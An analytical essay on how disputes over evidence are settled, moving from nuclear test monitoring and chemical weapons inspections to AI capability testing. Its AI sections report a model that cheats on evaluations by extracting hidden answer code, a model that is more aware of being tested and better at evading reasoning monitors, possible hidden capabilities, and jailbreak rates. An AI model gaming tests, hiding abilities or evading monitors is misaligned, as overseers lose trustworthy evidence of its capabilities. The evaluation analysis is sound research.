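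The difference comes mainly from the rock. Nevada is geologically active, and the hot material beneath it absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The older, more stable ground under Semipalatinsk absorbs less. American analysts who judged Soviet tests by experience in Nevada would therefore overestimate their yields unless they first subtracted a correction from the magnitude.

*Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) describes how the US government chose its correction. Defense Department studies had shown in the early 1970s that the two sites differed, but the government rejected the studies. In 1977 it accepted the principle and adopted a correction of 0.2 without explanation, although the evidence supported at least 0.4 for Semipalatinsk. The next table applies several corrections to the magnitude of 6.0 and then uses the Nevada formula.

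| Correction subtracted | Estimated yield | Within 150 kilotons? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 kilotons | No |
| 0.2 (US government, 1977) | 209 kilotons | No |
| 0.35 (a lower scientific estimate) | 137 kilotons | Yes |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh) | 103 kilotons | Yes |

If the correction is above about 0.32, the test that looked like a violation was legal. Whether the Soviet Union appeared to be cheating therefore depended on a technical choice that few politicians would have noticed.

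Evernden had helped discover the difference between the sites, so he was defending his own work, but he and Marsh had separate kinds of evidence. Explosions also produce waves that travel along the Earth's surface, and the deep rock hardly affects them. For 33 Soviet tests, the Nevada formula for P waves gave yields three to four times larger than the surface waves did. A correction of 0.45 made the two estimates agree at Semipalatinsk, and P-wave travel times supported the same correction.

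Even with the larger correction, several of the biggest Soviet tests since 1978 came out over the limit, at between 155 and 195 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh thought that small errors in the formulas, or differences in the rock, could explain the excess. That is plausible, because the magnitude scale is logarithmic and a small error in magnitude makes a large difference to the estimated yield. If the true magnitude in the example were 6.1 instead of 6.0, the Semipalatinsk formula would give 158 kilotons instead of 117. Seismology could rule out Soviet testing at double the limit, but not a test slightly over it.

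To estimate yields more accurately, the two sides needed data from explosions of known size at the Soviet site. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring equipment to its test site and measure a nuclear explosion at close range. Soviet scientists also released the yields of some older tests. Ringdal (1989) compared these with recordings made in Norway and found that another type of seismic wave could give very accurate estimates. A new protocol in 1990 allowed on-site measurements of larger tests, and the treaty entered into force that December. In 1997 the National Research Council described the yields at the major test sites as known, thanks to cooperation between Russian and American seismologists.

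Better relations made the visits possible, so the experiment was only partly responsible for the success. The Soviet Union also had less to fear from accurate measurements than North Korea did, because the measurements were likely to support the Soviet position.

### A tremor in western China

On February 6, 2026, DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test on June 22, 2020. Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the test ban treaty. DiNanno alleged that China had used "decoupling", setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock.

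The head of the test ban organisation, Robert Floyd, responded the same day. He said the international network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that it had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an interview in which a Chinese ambassador cited this statement to refute the accusation. But DiNanno alleged that China had designed the test to fall below the network's threshold, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence against his claim.

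American officials then disclosed that a station in Kazakhstan, part of the international network, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from the direction of China's old test site at Lop Nur, about 720 km away. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). In a second statement, published by CTBTO (2026), Floyd confirmed that the network had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but said these data alone were not enough to assess the cause with confidence.

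By then hardly anyone disputed the recording, but there was still disagreement about what had caused the tremor. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found that the tremor's compression waves were strong compared with its shear waves. Explosions produce this pattern, but earthquakes sometimes show it too, especially in data from a single good station. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

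For a small explosion packed tightly in hard rock, the Semipalatinsk formula converts a magnitude of 2.75 to about 5 tonnes of TNT. Khalturin and his colleagues also give a formula for the strongest signal that a charge in hard rock can produce, based partly on much smaller explosions. It gives about 3 tonnes. Liang cites an American scientific report that decoupling in rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so the real yield of a decoupled explosion could have been about 50 to 220 tonnes. The reduction in salt can reach a factor of 70, though China's known tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock. These figures are rough because neither formula comes from Lop Nur. They are consistent with a chemical blast of a few tonnes, a hidden nuclear test of a hundred tonnes or more, or an earthquake.

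Other evidence hasn't settled the matter. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no signs of a test that day, but a decoupled explosion might leave none at the surface. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's recordings from June 21 to 23 with a more sensitive method that looks for signals resembling those of past events in the same area. The routine bulletin listed one event in the region, but he found 30 possible events, which an analyst has yet to review. With so many weak signals, one more small tremor is less remarkable. Twenty of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining and other industry.

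Both governments had motives that might make others doubt them. Immediately before making the accusation, DiNanno mentioned President Trump's plan to resume American nuclear testing, and China called the accusation a pretext for those tests. But PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* notes that the State Department had complained in 2020 that China was blocking the organisation's access to data from Chinese seismic stations. An innocent country would gain little by blocking access, although secrecy about military sites is common.

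An inspection might have found radioactive traces or a cavity, but nobody can demand one until the treaty enters into force. Meanwhile, the United States has tried to get better at recognising such tests. On September 30, 2026, NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, announced that it had set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to help detect small nuclear explosions. According to Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, the experiment imitated a decoupled test. It may help analysts interpret the next suspicious tremor, but it can't provide readings from more stations for the one in 2020.

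If evidence ever showed a tiny nuclear experiment at Lop Nur, there could also be a dispute about whether the treaty forbids it, because the treaty's text does not define a nuclear explosion. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, describes the treaty as a "zero-yield" ban, which forbids even experiments that release a very small amount of energy from a self-sustaining chain reaction.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

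The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles. The two countries took disputes about it to the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private. Both sides had to agree to any result, so the commission could settle only disputes that both wanted to settle.

In the 1970s, private talks between the two governments were often enough to settle a dispute. When American satellites spotted unfamiliar Soviet missile silos, the Soviet side explained that they were launch control centres, and later evidence confirmed this. The Soviet Union objected to large shelters that hid American silos from its satellites during construction, and the United States eventually made them smaller. American officials also complained that the Soviet Union was using an air defence radar to track ballistic missiles, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. Privacy helped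 because each government could change what it was doing without admitting a violation.

The radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, was a harder case. American intelligence detected it in July 1983, while the Soviet Union was still building it. The ABM Treaty allowed new radars for early warning of missile attack only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, because a radar deep inside a country could help direct a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty prohibited. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia.

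Nobody disputed the radar's position or size. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty exempted. General Richard Ellis, the American representative on the commission, told his Soviet counterpart that the radar was a violation, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. A classified American report concluded that the radar couldn't track space launches. The dispute was thus partly about what the radar could do, which mattered only because the rule depended on the radar's purpose.

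The commission was poorly placed to help. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration played down the commission's role between 1981 and 1985, and that accusations in the press made useful talks harder. In 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of the US Congress visit the unfinished radar and take photographs. The visit produced more data, but the two governments still disagreed about the rule.

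Soviet officials privately knew they were in the wrong. In an internal note dated December 24, 1986, which George Washington University has published, the Soviet arms adviser Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because it faced inward. His government publicly denied the violation for almost three more years, and better evidence would not have persuaded officials who already agreed with the accusation.

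The Soviets were looking for an alternative to destroying the radar. At a review of the treaty in August 1988, a Soviet official informally suggested that the two countries run it together to track objects in deep space. He also said that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying it, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The American negotiator refused. The United States demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar, and said in a statement reproduced by FAS (1988), an American scientists' association, that it had been raising the issue for more than five years. It also said that new nuclear arms agreements were impossible while the radar stood, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported.

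The Soviet Union next handed the radar to its Academy of Sciences. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the dispute had become largely a matter of "face", with the Americans as determined to get an admission as the Soviets were to avoid one. American officials saw this too, and the State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memo to Secretary of State George Shultz, considered letting the Soviet Union dismantle the radar, reuse some of the equipment, and join in a statement about the treaty.

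In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The Soviet leadership had already decided to dismantle it. He said this gave Moscow the right to demand a clear answer about American radars in Greenland and England, which he accused the United States of modernising in violation of the same treaty. The treaty did not provide for a neutral panel that could have applied one reading of the rule to all three sites.

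### Iraq's missing weapons

In November 2002 the Security Council sent inspectors back to Iraq after almost four years. The United States claimed that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Iraq said it had destroyed its banned weapons in 1991, but it couldn't produce full records, and older documents left large quantities of chemical and biological agents unaccounted for.

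Blix, who now led the UN inspectorate, warned the Council not to assume that unaccounted-for weapons existed. American officials took the gaps in the records as a sign that Iraq was hiding something. Blix also suspected that Iraq had kept some weapons, but unlike Washington, he would not report that suspicion as fact. A missing record may mean a hidden weapon or poor bookkeeping, and the inspectors needed other evidence to tell which.

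Several narrower claims were easier to test. The IAEA found that documents describing Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger were forged. One letter carried the name of a minister who had left office years before its date. The agency also investigated aluminium tubes that the CIA believed were for enriching uranium. It found no evidence that they were for anything but rockets. Specialists in the US Energy Department already shared that view.

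The inspectors also settled one dispute against Iraq. The Council's rules banned missiles with a range of more than 150 km, and Iraq's own records showed that its Al Samoud 2 had flown up to 183 km in tests. Iraq argued that the finished missile, with its heavier equipment, would not fly as far. Blix asked a panel of experts from several countries to assess the design, and they concluded that it broke the limit. Iraq protested but began destroying the missiles on March 1, 2003, and had destroyed about 70 by the time the inspectors left.

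In under four months, the inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites. The United States had promised them incriminating information but did not deliver it. Ifft thinks the United States either held some back or never had it. Blix later said that inspectors had found something at sites suggested by intelligence agencies in only three cases, and that none of the finds were weapons of mass destruction. That record should have lowered confidence in the agencies' other claims. On March 7 he told the Council that the remaining work would take months, and less than two weeks later the United States and its allies invaded. In 2004 the American-led team that searched the country afterwards reported that it had found no stockpiles and that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

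The inspections narrowed the disagreement more than the political debate at the time suggested. Inspectors exposed forged evidence, weakened the case about the tubes and found a real violation. They could not prove that Iraq had no hidden weapons, and the American government was unwilling to wait while the chance of finding any continued to fall.

### The Douma cylinders

On April 7, 2018, an attack on the Syrian town of Douma, near Damascus, killed at least 43 people. Opposition groups and Western governments accused the Syrian air force of dropping chlorine. Syria and Russia said the government's opponents had staged the scene. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets a week later, before inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had reached the site.

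Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) first entered Douma, Syria, two weeks after the attack of April 2018. They found yellow gas cylinders at two buildings, one on a roof terrace and the other on a bed below a hole in the roof. Their interim report in July 2018 reported traces of chlorine compounds but no nerve agents. The final report, in March 2019, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine gas. The mission then had no mandate to name the attacker.

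In May 2019 an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, leaked. He thought it more likely that somebody had placed both cylinders by hand than that they had fallen from an aircraft, which would have supported the Russian account. Later leaks showed that in June 2018 a second inspector had objected that changes to a draft of the interim report misrepresented the evidence. He and others also doubted that the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine. The investigators largely had the same photographs, samples and interviews, so they disagreed mostly about how to interpret them.

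The OPCW responded mainly by investigating the leaks. In February 2020 its director general, Fernando Arias, said that the two men had played minor or limited roles and lacked much of the evidence that colleagues gathered later. He stood by the final report. Several independent experts had studied the cylinders for it, and their work supported the view that they had fallen from above. His answer was reasonable on the substance, but it came after nine months of leaks. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the organisation had considered Henderson's calculations and found them wrong, or had merely left them out.

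A separate OPCW team, set up to identify attackers, then reexamined the case. It considered 66 witness statements and data from 70 samples, had specialists model the impact of the cylinders and the spread of the gas, and tested the claim that somebody had staged the scene. In January 2023 it concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders. Syria and Russia rejected this report too, but it gave readers more to check than the earlier ones because it set out the rival explanation and the reasons for dismissing it.

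The OPCW could have avoided much of the trouble by publishing the dissent in 2019 with a reply. The US Senate committee proposed a similar remedy in 1999, when it asked for other bureaus' objections in an annex. Publishing the dissent wouldn't have satisfied Russia, which had an ally to protect, but it would have made the leaks much less damaging.

### Which procedures narrowed the disagreement

| Case | Evidence that could have settled it | Did monitors get it? | Result |
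|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992 | Samples from the two waste sites | No, North Korea refused | Agreement that the declaration was incomplete, but not on the amount |
| 150-kiloton limit | Soviet explosions of known size | Yes, from 1988 | Dispute largely over by 1990 |
| China, 2020 | More recordings, or an inspection | No, the treaty is not in force | Unresolved |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | An accepted reading of the rule | No, there was no neutral judge | Soviet admission after six years |
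| Iraq, 2002–2003 | More time and access | Only in part | Several claims settled, then war |
| Douma, 2018 | Open testing of both explanations | Yes, in 2023 | Stronger finding, which Syria and Russia rejected |

The most successful procedures gave both sides something new to measure, or put a narrow question to people outside the dispute. The joint experiments of 1988 replaced an argument about Nevada's rock with measurements at the Soviet site. The panel on Iraq's missile could answer in days because it had a design, flight records and a range limit in kilometres. It would have been far less useful to ask the panel whether Iraq was cooperating in good faith.

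Votes and official statements did less to change anyone's mind. The IAEA's Board put its finding on North Korea on record, and Floyd stated what he could not determine from his network's data. His statement was valuable because it stopped both governments from claiming the network's support. But neither the Board nor Floyd could produce the missing samples or recordings. The Standing Consultative Commission had solved problems in the 1970s by letting each side adjust quietly. In the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, it mainly gave the two governments a place to repeat their positions, until the Soviet leadership decided that a new arms agreement was worth more than the radar.

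Disputes are also easier to resolve when the suspected country is willing to accept a test. The Soviet Union let American scientists measure yields at Semipalatinsk when accurate measurements were likely to clear it, while North Korea kept inspectors away from waste that would probably have incriminated it. Procedures that depend on consent will therefore clear innocent countries more often than they expose guilty ones. Monitors can partly make up for this by collecting evidence before a dispute begins, when a country has less reason to refuse. The IAEA could challenge North Korea's declaration because its inspectors had taken samples months before the dispute began.

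## Settling disputes about AI evidence

Competent laboratories that analyse the same plutonium should get much the same answer, but competent teams that test the same AI model can get very different ones. The result depends on how they set up the test and score what the model does. American seismologists had a similar problem when their view of whether a Soviet explosion looked legal depended on one correction. AI testers have to make many such choices, and may have to reconsider them for a new model.

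### One model with three scores

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's capability by its "time horizon". This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers give the model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and run each one six times. They then fit a curve that shows how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

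In June 2026 METR tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model the group had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
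| Left those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None published |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement, but there is a case for each rule. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, so counting the run as a failure makes sense. But it hasn't shown that it can't do the task either, which is a reason to leave the run out. And a government worried about hacking could reasonably count the run as a success, because a model that breaks into the test has demonstrated that skill.

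A simplified example shows why the choice can matter so much. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of runs on one-hour tasks. In 100 runs on 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 45, cheats in 25 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 60% (45 out of 75) if testers leave out the runs with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the one-hour and 16-hour results, crosses 50% at about 13, 30 and 91 hours respectively. The curve is fairly flat there, so a moderate change in the success rate moves the crossing a long way.

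METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. Two teams could therefore use the same tasks and scoring rule and still disagree because one told the model more clearly what it mustn't do.

### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out. Humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two "harnesses", the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

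| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. At maximum effort, changing only the harness raised the score by about 36 percentage points and cut the cost of the test from about $26,000 to about $17,000.

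OpenAI objected to the standard harness before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Its paper *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly because the official test left both settings off. A company has an interest in the version that gives it a higher score, but ARC Prize now reports scores from both the standard harness and the adapter. It uses the first to compare companies and the second to find out what a model can do with its maker's tools.

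According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including one of TNW's own, soon compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness, so the comparison greatly exaggerated the progress between the two models.

Governments could make the same mistake on purpose. A government that wanted to accuse a rival of passing a capability limit would quote 99.9%, and the rival would quote 62.7%. The higher figure is the better guide for a limit on what a model can do, since a developer would use its best software. The standard harness is better for comparing two countries' models, although it may still disadvantage a model whose maker designed it to work differently.

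### Tests and real work

The ranking of models can also depend on the subject tested. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering, Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. An agreement that put extra duties on "the most capable model" would therefore apply to a different company depending on which index it used.

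A long time horizon in tests may also be weak evidence of performance in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the October figure was 35%. On these estimates, the agents' 50% time horizon would be a few hours at most. Success rates also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

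Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to challenge forecasts based on METR's chart. He calculates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates derived from METR's tests are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

Part of the gap comes from which people are timed. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. METR's tasks also have clearer instructions than most jobs, and answers that a computer can check. The companies' figures, however, depend on their own estimates of how long a person would need, which outsiders can't check.

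Naam's criticism is a good reason not to treat a 40-hour horizon as proof that a model can replace a researcher for a week. The criticism is weaker if the danger is hacking, because a break-in has a clear result. Baker and colleagues argue more generally that even if monitors can confirm a score beyond doubt, somebody still has to show that limiting the score addresses the governments' original concern.

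### What DeepSeek spent

American and Chinese developers rarely see each other's records, so their disputes involve a lack of evidence as well as these measurement problems. The best-known dispute concerns the Chinese company DeepSeek. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Many commentators took this as the cost of building a frontier model from scratch, and some Americans called the figure a deception.

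DeepSeek had explained in the same report that the $5.576 million covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis, an American firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation as those used in the run and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. The two figures are compatible because the $5.576 million is the cost of renting chips for that run, while the $1.6 billion is the cost of buying the equipment.

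Outsiders can partly check the smaller figure. DeepSeek published the model, so anyone can confirm that it uses about 37 billion of its internal values for each word fragment it processes. By DeepSeek's account, it trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. A standard rule of thumb multiplies these two numbers by six:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Spread over 2.788 million chip-hours, 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations comes to about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, or about a third of the speed assumed in the earlier examples. That rate is believable, so the claim is physically possible, but the check doesn't prove it because DeepSeek also supplied the figure for the amount of training data. Under an agreement that limited compute, however, the dollar cost would hardly matter, and both sides could have argued about the total number of operations instead.

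### Which chips it used

The dispute over chips is harder to settle because a finished model contains no reliable record of the hardware that trained it. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with American export rules, and companies could legally sell it to China until the United States tightened those rules in October 2023. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek also had large numbers of the banned H100 and had tried to obtain chips through shell companies in South-East Asia. The official provided no supporting documents. Nvidia replied that, as far as it could tell, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

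DeepSeek later acknowledged, in material published with its September 2025 paper in *Nature*, that it owned older A100 chips and had used them in early stages of its work. The first account of the hardware was therefore incomplete. The United States had restricted A100 exports in 2022, but owning some of the chips doesn't show a violation, since DeepSeek's parent company had bought many before then.

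Purchase records, serial numbers and a visit to the data centre would probably settle most of this dispute. But DeepSeek has no duty to provide any of these, and the American government may not want to reveal how it learned about the shell companies. Nvidia is also a poor judge because it wants to keep selling chips to China.

### American tests of Chinese models

The dispute over safety tests is easier to settle because both sides can examine the same model. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published detailed results to support its finding that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones. R1-0528, which the centre considered DeepSeek's most secure model, answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre also found that an American model cost 35%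 less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

DeepSeek had given a milder account two weeks earlier in the *Nature* paper. It rated the safety of its original R1 model as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and said that a separate system for filtering risky requests made the model much safer. But it admitted that people could trick R1 into giving dangerous answers, such as plans for making explosives.

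These accounts differ less than they seem to, because they concern different versions of R1 and compare them with different American models. DeepSeek's filter protects people who use the company's own service, but anyone who downloads the model can leave the filter out. A government deciding whether to let its officials use DeepSeek's website should test the whole service, while one worried about terrorists should test the downloaded model without the filter.

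A third country could do both. If it used the same questions and the same trick on Chinese and American models, it could at least check whether the 94% and 8% figures were right, and Chinese officials would have less reason to doubt the result.

### Training on a rival's outputs

American companies also accuse Chinese developers of "distillation", or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The technique is common and often legitimate, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had done this, but did not publish it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It traced the accounts through internet addresses, technical details of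 the requests and information from other companies. By its count, DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of the exchanges, or roughly 1%.

DeepSeek had addressed the earlier accusation in material published with its *Nature* paper, saying that it had not deliberately included other models' answers in the training data for R1's base model. That data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 might have learned from them indirectly.

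This explanation is plausible, and it weakens a popular piece of evidence, that some Chinese models identify themselves as ChatGPT. Such a model may simply have been trained on many ChatGPT answers posted online. Anthropic's account records are stronger evidence because they concern what people did, but they can't show how much of the material went into a particular model. They also concern a different company's product, so they neither prove nor disprove the claim about R1.

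Settling the dispute would take evidence from both sides, because the American companies have the answers they sent to suspicious accounts and the Chinese companies have their training data. A neutral team could search the training data for long, distinctive answers that had never appeared on a public web page. Thousands of matches would make the innocent explanation hard to believe. Finding none would not clear the developer, which might have reworded the answers or shown the team incomplete data.

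### A limit of 40 hours

Suppose two rival governments agree to hold consultations whenever a developer in either country has a model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours or more. One of them then finds a model that produces the same results as GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is below the threshold, but it is above the threshold under either of the other rules.

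The intervals make the disagreement worse. The first, from 5 to 40 hours, just reaches the limit, so if it is read as a range of probabilities, the model has about a 2.5% chance of being over the limit. The interval around 71 hours puts that chance at roughly 75%, if the errors below the estimate follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Changing the scoring rule therefore moves the model from almost certainly under the limit to probably over it.

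Even these percentages imply more certainty than is justified, because METR considered its tests unreliable above 16 hours. The governments in the example have set a limit that the tests can't reliably measure. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These may have extended the range that the tests can measure, but adding tasks can also make new results hard to compare with old ones. METR (2026) acknowledged that enlarging an earlier set of tasks in January slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. Forty hours on the new test may not mean the same as 40 hours on the old one, so monitors would have to run both tests on several models to work out how to convert between them.

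A monitor in this position shouldn't announce only one of the three numbers. Its report might look like this, using METR's results as an example.

| Part of the report | What the monitor would write |
|---|---|
| Raw results | The outcome of every run, the human time for each task, and a full record of each suspected case of cheating |
| Scoring rule | Cheating counts as failure, as the parties agreed before the test |
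| Estimate and interval | 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours |
| Rival readings | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) without the cheating runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success |
| Confidence | Low, because the tests are unreliable above 16 hours. The monitor can't say whether the model has reached 40 hours |
| Test that would decide | 100 new tasks of about 40 hours each, with the known loopholes closed |

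The monitor could add other evidence under "confidence". METR doubted that GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead of other models, partly because of the long-term trend and partly because of test scores that OpenAI had shared. This evidence makes the figure of more than 270 hours hard to believe, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 11 and 71 hours.

The last item in the report would be expensive. With 100 tasks, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about 10 percentage points, and with 30 tasks it is about 18. Repeating the same tasks is a poor substitute for adding more. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so repeating those gave the testers no new information. To confirm the length of 100 tasks, at least one skilled person would have to complete each one, which comes to 4,000 hours, or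 about two years' work for one person. The monitor would need to have the tasks ready before a dispute began.

Since consultations take little effort, the governments could also agree to hold one whenever the interval includes 40 hours. METR's usual scoring rule would then be enough to start talks. A developer that wanted to avoid consultations would have a reason to help the testers get a more precise result. But a hostile monitor would also benefit from careless work, since a badly run test produces a wide interval. To prevent this, the agreement would need to set a minimum number of tasks.

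### A procedure for disputed results

The governments should agree on the tasks, the harness, the effort setting and the treatment of cheating before anyone knows which choice will favour whom. Negotiating these takes time, and a more precise description of the test makes it easier for developers to train their models to pass or fail it. The governments can limit this training by publishing the scoring rules but keeping the tasks secret.

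The method will also go out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. An agreement written in 2024 might well have had no rule for a model that steals the test answers. A small technical committee could revise the method every six months, and the old version would remain in force until both sides accepted the change.

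Testers should keep the exact version of the model, the instructions it received and a record of everything it did. They can deposit a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Storing the logs is cheap, but they may reveal trade secrets or a working method of attack. They may also be incomplete. For example, ARC Prize can't see the hidden reasoning that its Provider Adapter preserves, whereas OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning.

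A developer might also delete logs or refuse to hand them over. Baker and colleagues mention that an agreement could define non-cooperation as a procedural violation, which is roughly how the IAEA's Board dealt with North Korea.

**Two teams could repeat the test.** Each side could choose one team, and the teams would work separately until both had recorded their results. METR's full test takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, including time for people to review suspected cheating. Both teams would need access to the same unreleased model, and Britain's experience in 2026 shows that this access isn't guaranteed. If their results differ, the teams can exchange test harnesses and scoring rules one at a time until they find the cause.

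Both teams may be wrong even if their results agree, because a model may recognise both teams' tests and behave better than usual or hide what it can do. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

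In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR took some comfort from the model's fairly obvious misbehaviour, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. Two clean reports on such a model would therefore be weak evidence that it is safe.

The teams could compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work inside the company. They could also train it briefly on similar tasks, which may bring out an ability it was holding back. The first check requires much deeper access than most testers have, and METR thinks ordinary tests before release can't rule out that a model is holding back. The second changes the model, so the developer could object that the teams had created the ability they claimed to find.

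If one team disagrees with the main finding, the same report should include its reasons. The chemical weapons inspectors should have done this with Henderson's assessment of the Douma cylinders. Including the dissent takes little work, but a government could quote it out of context. A page limit and a reply from the other team would help readers judge how serious the objection was.

Companies can also keep dissent out of a report by controlling the text. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said the review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 for ten working days that September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR signed off on the final text and said it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

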